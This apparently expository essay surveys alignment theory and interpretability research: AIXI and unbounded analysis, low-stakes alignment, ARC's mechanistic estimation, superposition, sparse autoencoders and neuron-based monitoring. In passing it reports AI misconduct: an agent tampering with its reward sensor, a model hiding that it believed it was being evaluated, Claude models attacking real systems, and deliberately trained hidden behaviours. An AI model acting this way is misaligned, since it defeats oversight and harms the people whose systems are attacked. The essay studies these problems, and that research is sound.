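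An upper bound in those ranges is enough, because a zero with real part greater than ½ would make the combination oscillate widely enough to exceed the bound in some range. So no zero lies to the right of the critical line, and since the zeros are symmetric about the line, none lies to the left.

The finite-field analogue was thus a stepping stone, but the proofs by Weil, Deligne and Stepanov had been available for at least about 50 years without leading to a proof of the original hypothesis. Alpöge made progress by finding a new proof of the finite-field case whose ingredients had counterparts among the whole numbers. Experts did not expect a proof of the original hypothesis so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

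The connection with the October strip result is less direct. In the outline above, the proof excludes all zeros to the right of ½ at once, without starting from a narrower strip, and it doesn't count zeros on the line. But Alpöge credits another part of OpenAI's release, which he calls the Siegel argument. Its result was weaker than what another method already gave, so it would have been easy to ignore. He recognized the argument as Stepanov's method without multiplicity, so he looked for a way to put the multiplicity back.

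It may take time to establish what else in the proof comes from earlier work. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, as of 22 November, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a Lean version with only about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is an unfinished 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not yet prove any of them outright.

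## Restricted problems in alignment theory: unlimited computation, low stakes and small networks

The general alignment problem has no precise statement, unlike the mathematical problems settled in late 2026, which had precise statements long before anyone solved them. Alignment theorists therefore often restrict the problem, partly to get a question they can state exactly. Some study AI systems that debate before a human judge, quantilizers (agents that choose at random among the better ordinary actions), agents that people can safely interrupt, or fixed models of human rationality. Three other lines of work assume unlimited computing power, low stakes, or a small network with random weights. In each case the researchers gave reasons for expecting their results to carry over.

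### Unlimited computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Unbounded analysis* recommends first asking how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power. Its main example is chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation of the game, a search no real computer could finish. Practical programs search a smaller tree of moves and estimate the value of the positions where they stop, for example by counting pieces. It took 47 years and several new ideas to get from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue's victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

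Shannon's program was still a step towards practical chess programs, because they also search a tree of moves. Edgar Allan Poe did not have that idea in 1836, when he argued that no machine could play chess. He wrote that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from another. A bigger machine would not have helped Poe, because he could not have said what it should do.

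Any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one, so if nobody can write a program for the unlimited computer, nobody can write one for a real computer either. But a program that works on the unlimited computer may be too slow on a real one, as brute-force search for a Hamiltonian path is on large graphs. Studying the unlimited case is therefore useful mainly when the obstacle is a missing concept rather than a lack of speed.

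In an account of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) approach, Nate Soares argues that alignment is such a case. He contrasts two problems. The first is to earn as much reward as possible from an unknown environment, which Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI solves by brute force. AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations and discards those that don't match what it has seen. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so simpler programs count more. Then it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

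The second problem is to write a program that makes as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Soares supposes that we have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, and don't mind how it gets the carbon. Nobody knows how to write the program, even though these assumptions remove the need for speed and for any account of human values.

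AIXI doesn't solve the diamond problem because it treats each program on its list as a black box that outputs observations and rewards. If we rewarded it whenever a sensor detected diamond, the plan with the highest reward would probably be to tamper with the sensor. A diamond maximizer has to look inside its model of the world and work out how much diamond there is. It also has to keep the same goal when the model changes, for instance from describing matter as atoms to describing it as protons, neutrons and electrons.

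More computing power can make this worse, since a more thorough search is more likely to find ways to tamper with the sensor. Giving the solver more resources never makes a problem harder in complexity theory, but it can in alignment, because the system that gets the resources is also the source of the danger.

### Agents that are part of their environment

One objection is that a real agent may differ in kind from an unlimited one. AIXI sits outside its environment and affects it only through its chosen actions. It needs more computation than any program can perform, so none of the programs it considers as models of its environment describes a world that contains AIXI. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it can damage its own hardware and has to predict a world larger than itself.

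*Unbounded analysis* accepts much of this. It notes that nobody has an unbounded solution once the agent can, for example, drop an anvil on its own head. It proposes adding the missing feature as a new requirement and trying again, and uses the "tiling agents" problem as an example. In this problem, an agent wants to build a successor that keeps its goals. With unlimited computing power it could simulate the successor exactly, but then it would have to be larger than the successor, and each generation would be weaker than the last. Simulation removes the difficulty that made the problem interesting, so the new requirement is that the agent must approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Even with unlimited time to search for proofs, nobody knew how to build such an agent. *Unbounded analysis* treats a paper being very easy to write as a warning sign that its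 restriction removes too much.

It is much less clear that solving these problems would help with real systems. Soares compares the method to reductions in mathematics and mentions Fermat's Last Theorem. But Wiles could rely on Ribet's theorem, whereas nobody has proved that a diamond maximizer for a Jupiter-sized computer would lead to an aligned system on an ordinary one.

Soares relies instead on precedents. Turing and Church developed the theory of computation before there were computers, and Kolmogorov put probability on firm foundations. He adds that the founders of DeepMind, who included Shane Legg, named the completion of Legg's thesis, which built on Hutter's theory, as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. These examples show that the approach can work, but he doesn't say how often similar efforts have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares later came to feel that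 their past alignment research had failed. Their work on restricted problems identified several obstacles, and AIXI made it possible to describe a misaligned agent exactly, but none of this has yet led to a method for aligning real systems.

### Low stakes

Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) restricts the setting to low-stakes situations, in which we care very little about any small number of decisions. AI systems in such a situation can't quickly seize control or corrupt their own training. If they start to behave badly, people have time to collect new data and retrain them before anything irreversible happens.

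His formal version concerns a system that makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before people can retrain it on the results of an earlier one. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most proportional to

ρk√T.

If ρ is 1 and k is 10, and we ignore the constant factor, the permitted loss is 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and 10,000 over a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision. But if a single decision can cause a loss of 10,000, the permitted loss over the first 10,000 decisions is 10 million, so the guarantee is useless.

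Christiano argues that in this setting the main difficulty is finding a good objective to train on, a problem often called outer alignment. He splits the total loss into one part per decision. Suppose a system that is aligned throughout would achieve a utility of 100. After the real system's first decision, the most an aligned system could achieve from there is 99. After the second it is 97, and after the third and last it is 96. The losses from the three decisions are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to the total loss of 4. An objective that measured these losses correctly would therefore be enough, provided that training kept them small.

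Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its error on recent data. For simple models whose loss is convex (shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips), it has a guarantee of the required form. When the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but the total extra loss from adapting grows only as √T.

Christiano says he can't prove the same bound for neural networks, because they are not convex. He expects something similar to hold if the aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, which we would have to show for any satisfactory alignment method anyway. He also says that nobody can compute the true loss from a decision, since its effects may take years to appear.

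The low-stakes problem is not trivial. Christiano describes a world in which every large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people did not understand the steps, because nobody would know what to correct. A later commenter on his post argues that existing techniques have more or less solved the low-stakes problem, but concedes there is no formal proof. That may be true when people can judge the decisions involved, which they cannot do in Christiano's example.

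### Whether the two halves make a whole

Christiano divides alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem, which assumes that no single decision does great harm, and the problem of handling catastrophes. A solution to the second problem has to make that assumption true, and good average behaviour doesn't guarantee it. A system that makes a catastrophic decision once in 10 million times behaves very well on average, but over 10 million decisions it has about a 63% chance of making at least one.

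Suppose someone found a way to ensure that a model never makes a catastrophic decision. The argument about total loss would still work, with ρ covering only the decisions the model might actually make. To that extent, solving the two halves would solve the whole problem. But the low-stakes half relies on constant retraining, which changes the model each time, so the guarantee against catastrophes would have to hold for every new version before it made its first decision.

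The halves also differ in how reliable the objective must be. In a low-stakes world, an objective that is wrong about one decision in a million is good enough, because the mistake does little harm. The same objective would fail to prevent a catastrophe if it were wrong about the catastrophic decision. A solution to the first half might therefore need substantial strengthening before it could be used in the second. Christiano expects some overlap, since a good objective probably requires finding out what information the model has, which would also help to detect a model that is behaving well only until it has a chance to do harm.

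He started with low stakes partly because he could state that problem exactly but did not yet know how to formulate the other.

### Predicting a network's behaviour from its weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is now working on part of the second half. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple scheme in which one AI system labels each output of a model as catastrophic or not. Developers then search for inputs that make catastrophic outputs likely, and train the model to make those outputs unlikely.

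This requires estimating how often the model fails. The usual way is to run the model on a sample of inputs, but a failure that occurs on one input in a million has about a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 samples. ARC wants to estimate the failure rate from the network's weights instead.

The central conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the matching sampling principle, is that for any computation with random inputs, some "mechanistic" method estimates the average output at least as well as sampling does. According to Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles behaviour already examined.

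In Winer's example, each number up to 2<sup>30</sup> scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose the scores of 100 of these numbers add up to 12. Sampling gives an estimate of 12/100, or 0.12. A mechanistic estimate assumes the other scores cancel out, so it divides 12 by 2<sup>30</sup>, which gives about 0.00000001. The Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when Winer wrote in June 2026, implies that the scores up to N never add up to much more than √N. If it is true, the average here is about 0.00003 at most, so the mechanistic estimate is far closer.

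ARC's best-known result applies this idea to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to every entry. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) choose the weights at random and then estimate that particular network's average output over random Gaussian (bell-shaped) inputs.

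The average output of a first-layer neuron can be calculated exactly. Suppose the neuron adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, where the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum is Gaussian with variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its average after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

In later layers the values are only approximately Gaussian. Wu and colleagues describe the distribution of these values by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. Their method, cumulant propagation, computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to some order K. In a wide random network the higher cumulants have little effect, because each neuron sums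 many nearly independent inputs.

For a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster. The proof treats the number of layers as fixed, requires ε to be at most about 1/n, and covers polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU.

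In tests on ReLU networks with a width of 256, the best versions of cumulant propagation beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that track cumulants up to order 4 did worse than sampling.

The advantage is greater for rare events, which matter most for preventing catastrophes. In one test, cumulant propagation estimated the probability that a value in the last hidden layer exceeds a threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of roughly 1 in 570,000. With the same computation, sampling does worse at such probabilities than guessing zero.

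### Deep networks and trained networks

Large models have many layers, and depth is an obstacle even when the weights are random. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error for a network with L hidden layers of width n is at most proportional to (L/n)<sup>K</sup>. If so, when K is 3, increasing the depth from 4 layers to 32 at the same width could multiply the error by 8³ = 512.

An open contest confirmed that depth is difficult. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd asked participants to predict the average outputs of random networks from their weights, using any method within a fixed amount of computation. The first phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers then made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, to give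 methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. This lowered L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the 4-layer, 256-wide networks on which Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling.

Training is a more serious obstacle. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the estimate each time training changes the weights. Without that step, the result does not apply to trained networks.

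Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and cumulant propagation would leave them out. ARC hopes to supply the method with "advice" that identifies the ones to track. The advice might be a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. In an early experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random networks.

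The advice may be impossible to recover from a trained network. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights might hide dangerous behaviour in the same way. ARC therefore plans to watch for structure as it appears during training. But Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such structure, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

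ARC also lacks a way to learn about a real model's inputs from examples, which its method would need because those inputs do not follow a known formula. It still needs a precise measure of good behaviour too, which Winer considers the most neglected part of its agenda. Finding such a measure is close to the half of the problem that Christiano began with in 2021.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has continued to study other computations with random parameters. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) considers a type of average that includes the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s. Each new success makes the matching sampling principle more credible, but a recent result shows that such cases can be misleading.

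The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimate could always do slightly better and keep the corresponding sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is possible for several problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires only that estimates be as good as sampling.

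### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's plan assumes that whenever a network behaves surprisingly, something in its structure explains why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed a similar principle for mathematics. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, we would expect there to be an explanation.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input and 3n output bits. C has the surprising property if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. For n = 10, 2<sup>20</sup> inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about 1,024 of them would also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 10<sup>445</sup>.

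Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones. The conjecture is that there is always some reason of this kind that a computer can check. More precisely, it states that there is a polynomial-time program V, which receives a circuit and a piece of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, there is advice of polynomial length that makes V accept;
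- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Allowing V to accept a few such circuits makes the claim much weaker. The advice is then only a reason to think that the circuit might have the property, not a proof that it does.

ARC rejected several easier versions. In one, the surprising property was that an ordinary circuit outputs 1 on every input. But many deep random circuits are constant anyway, and V could test a few inputs without using any advice. In another, about the number of triangles in a random network, the principle turned out to be true, but for a reason too specific to be very relevant to neural networks.

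Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC says that unless the fault lay only in the wording, a refutation might lead it to give up its belief that neural networks are explainable in this sense and change direction. This makes the conjecture a useful test of the whole programme. A proof would help less, because it would show only that suitable advice exists. ARC would still have to find that advice for trained networks instead of circuits.

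### Insights and accumulated cases

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that solving more and more cases will produce a general solution. He argues that breakthroughs on hard scientific problems usually rest on an insight that can be explained compellingly, such as Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. Listeners may doubt that the idea is right, but they should see that it would matter a great deal if it were. In machine learning, trying many loosely motivated ideas often improves results measurably. Ngo thinks the same approach is misleading in alignment, because training for general intelligence also pushes towards misalignment. A proposal may then look good only because nobody can see its flaw any more. He allows that alignment might turn out to be mostly an engineering problem, which would make major insights less necessary.

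The mathematical cases partly support Ngo. The solution to Polya's ship problem depends on one remark about relative motion, and Ribet's theorem did more toward proving Fermat's Last Theorem than verifying it for millions of exponents. But one reader objected that insights often look compelling only in hindsight, and Ricci flow is arguably an example. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also fits Ngo's view poorly, because it was found before anyone could fully explain it.

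Ngo also asks, more modestly, that researchers say exactly which part of a proposal is meant to solve the hardest part of the problem. ARC's answer is the advice that would extend its estimates from random networks to trained ones, but ARC has not yet found a way to produce that advice.

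## Toy models in interpretability: what carried over to large networks, 2021 to 2026

The Alignment Research Center has not yet extended its estimates from small random networks to trained ones. Interpretability researchers also began with very small networks, but they trained theirs, and they have since had five years to look in large language models for what they found in the small ones. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. In its most ambitious form, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer the network's computation, which might let them detect a dangerous model that behaves well in every test.

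### Induction heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers, which have two kinds of layer. Attention layers contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers are multilayer perceptrons that process each token separately. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, alternates between the two kinds and has 96 of each.

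In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. They hoped to find simple patterns they could later apply to larger models.

Elhage and colleagues found heads in the two-layer models that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. A head in the first layer copies information about the first "Harry" to the next token, "Potter". At the second "Harry", a head in the second layer uses that information to find "Potter" and makes it a more likely prediction. They named this second head an induction head. One-layer models don't have induction heads, because the second head needs the output of the first.

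If this explanation is right, induction heads should work even on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested them on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where normal patterns of language don't help, and the heads still attended to the correct earlier tokens.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for induction heads in 34 transformers of different sizes. Analysing the weights is much more complicated in large models with MLP layers, so they identified the heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. The heads formed early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as the models acquired most of their in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of in-context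 learning shifted too.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports switching off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. It rates the evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. The evidence that these heads contribute something in large models is better, since some of them do more than copy, such as matching words across languages when the model translates.

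Induction heads carried over from two-layer models to models with many layers, although it is less certain how much of a large model's behaviour they explain. The method that revealed them, reading the mechanism directly from the weights, carried over much less well. MLP layers were the main obstacle, and Elhage and colleagues had already called their lack of progress on these layers a major weakness in 2021.

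### The toy model of superposition

MLP layers were hard to understand because many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible explanation they called superposition, in which a network stores more features (meaningful properties of the input) than it has neurons.

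In their toy model, the input x is a list of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>h + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the compressed space, and the network uses the same direction to read the feature out. The entries of b are learned constants called biases. Training minimizes the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

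With five features and two compressed numbers, h is a point in the plane. If the features are nearly always active, the network stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and does not store the other three. When S is 0.8, it stores four features in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. When S is 0.9, it stores all five, in directions that form a pentagon.

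The opposite pairs work because of ReLU. Let features A, B, C and D point right, left, up and down, each with length 1, in a network with no bias. If only A is active, at 0.8, then h = (0.8, 0). Before ReLU, the outputs are 0.8 for A, −0.8 for B, and 0 for C and D. ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so all four values are correct. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.5, they partly cancel, giving h = (0.3, 0), and the network outputs 0.3 for A and 0 for B, which are both wrong. But when S is 0.8, A and B are both active in only 4% of inputs.

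In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1, the output for each of its neighbours is cos 72°, about 0.31, instead of 0. A bias of −0.1, together with slightly longer vectors, keeps the correct output at 1 and lowers the false ones to 0.24. This error is tolerable because it rarely gets larger: when the sparsity S is 0.9, at most one of the five features is active in 92% of inputs. Without ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss.

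The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a large network could in principle store a huge number of features. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be noisily simulating much larger ones, but warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

The toy model shows that superposition can arise in ordinary training when the data consist of sparse features, but not that superposition is why real neurons are polysemantic. The AI Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes. In the simplest, two neurons have room to store two features in perpendicular directions, but those directions don't line up with the neurons. If they lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, for example, each neuron responds to both features.

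### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the explanation, researchers have to recover the features' directions before they can understand the network. In the pentagon example, any input with a single active feature puts h on one of five rays from the origin. Someone who saw only many values of h could find the rays, and so the features.

A sparse autoencoder is one attempt to do this for a real network. It is a second network that expands a layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces) into a much longer list, then reconstructs them from that list. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and lists with many active entries, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each set of activations from a few active entries. Researchers hope these entries are the features. From 2023 they trained autoencoders on increasingly large language models and found many entries that were easier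 to interpret than neurons.

An entry can be easy to interpret without being useful. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, at the practical task of detecting kinds of harmful requests absent from the training data. The team gave autoencoder research less priority, and by December it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering altogether. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains this change and recommends working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measuring progress empirically.

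Other researchers trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They found that the usual summary scores often can't show whether an autoencoder has found an artifact or something the network learned.

The method can still be useful despite these results. A June 2026 contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool, and the DeepMind test covered only one kind of task. The method carried over to large networks in that it runs on them and produces entries people can often label, but there is much less evidence that these entries are the units the network computes with.

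### The return to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Roughly, tracing a behaviour through the network takes no more neurons than it would autoencoder features, so the researchers could trace it without training an autoencoder.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped find the original evidence for superposition, raised a more radical challenge. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* now argues that the two misread the circuit, because no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. Cammarata knows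 of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% are in the new version. The network remains largely interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, neurons cover broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

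This was a direct test of what the toy model suggested, and the result was the opposite. A likely reason is that features in the basic toy model are independent, so no broader concept covers several of them. The network can only drop a feature or let it overlap with an unrelated one. Elhage and colleagues also tried features that tend to occur together, but wrote that they were far from a comprehensive theory of such cases.

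Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent oddities come from neurons that began detecting related things during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single function.

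A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed measurements for another Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero for each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. A short description of a neuron was enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether it would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

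Work from the Anthropic Fellows Program in November supports part of this picture. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the token "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

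The strongest objection so far is that an explanation of a large network can have too many parts to be easy to understand, even if each neuron is easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

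The same post points out that Tigges and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity arose because the router had already sorted the tokens. Nobody has yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, and inneratom-ai has not yet run its planned test of the 90% estimate.

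Image models also provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, explanations that use single neurons are less complete and harder to understand than ones that use principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so an outdated architecture might explain this result as well. For the newest systems, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with unpublished architectures.

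Superposition is therefore a much less convincing explanation of polysemantic neurons than it was in 2022. If Cammarata is right, the toy model is like Sipser and Fortnow's oracle result for coNP, which was correct about an artificial setting but which researchers took as evidence about the real one.

But superposition may still matter between layers. Each transformer layer adds its output to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* points out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as this stream has dimensions. By halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have added their outputs to it. Their output directions can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron has a clear function.

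### From full explanation to monitoring

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was now giving priority to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. For years, the team's main aim had been to fully understand networks by breaking them into interpretable components.

Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of the reasons for the change concern urgency. Developers need to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened, including cyberattacks by Claude models on real systems. They also rely on reading a model's written reasoning, which may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

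The announcement is therefore only weak evidence that full explanation is impossible. It came weeks after the new findings on neurons had made one obstacle to full explanation look smaller. But two of the best-known interpretability teams have put the original aim aside within about a year, and neither had come close to achieving it for a large model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that does not search for components. One language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Like a sparse autoencoder, the pair is trained on reconstruction, but it produces ordinary text instead of a list of features. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model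 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors in production, but these tools are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Neurons may be useful for this narrower aim too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in open models to detect harmful text, without additional training. These neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours deliberately trained into a model.

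## Does alignment have barrier theorems?

Anthropic's interpretability team set aside its goal of fully explaining networks without knowing whether that goal is impossible or just very difficult. In complexity theory, a barrier theorem can sometimes settle such a question. Researchers have also proved negative results about alignment, but most are of a different kind.

### Three kinds of negative result

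Some negative results show that a task is impossible or requires a lot of resources. For example, no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size computes parity. A barrier theorem, such as the relativization barrier, instead shows that a type of argument can't settle a question, but leaves the question open.

A worst-case result shows only that the hardest instances take a lot of computation. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) mentions quicksort, a sorting method. A simple version needs 499,500 comparisons to sort 1,000 items that arrive in the worst order, but only about 11,000 on average. NP-completeness also describes the worst case, so a problem can be NP-complete even if most of the instances that come up in practice are easy.

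If a task is impossible, researchers have to change their goal. A barrier theorem is only a reason to change their method, and after a worst-case result they have to find out whether their own instances are among the hard ones.

### Rice's theorem

The best-known negative result about checking programs is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide whether any given program has it.

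For example, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever outputs a certain dangerous command. Given any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P, discards its output, and then outputs the command. Q outputs the command if and only if P stops. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved no program can do.

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly judge whether every possible program is safe. But developers need to judge only the program they plan to use, and they can choose one that is easy to judge. They might write a proof of safety along with the program and use a checker that accepts a program only if its proof is valid. This checker rejects some safe programs, but it never accepts an unsafe one. The operating system kernel seL4, for example, has a computer-checked proof that its code meets its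 specification.

Designing a neural network in this way is harder, because its weights come from training and nobody has an exact specification of harmful behaviour. Neither difficulty comes from Rice's theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to a single run of a network that reads inputs of limited length, since one could in principle test every input. But with 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible inputs, so the question is how much computation checking takes.

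### The cost of reaching agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a communication problem. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a value from 0 to 1, but the agents may not know which state they are in. Each agent starts with its own prior, the probabilities it assigns to the states. The agents exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, their expected values must be within 0.1 of each other more than 95% of the time.

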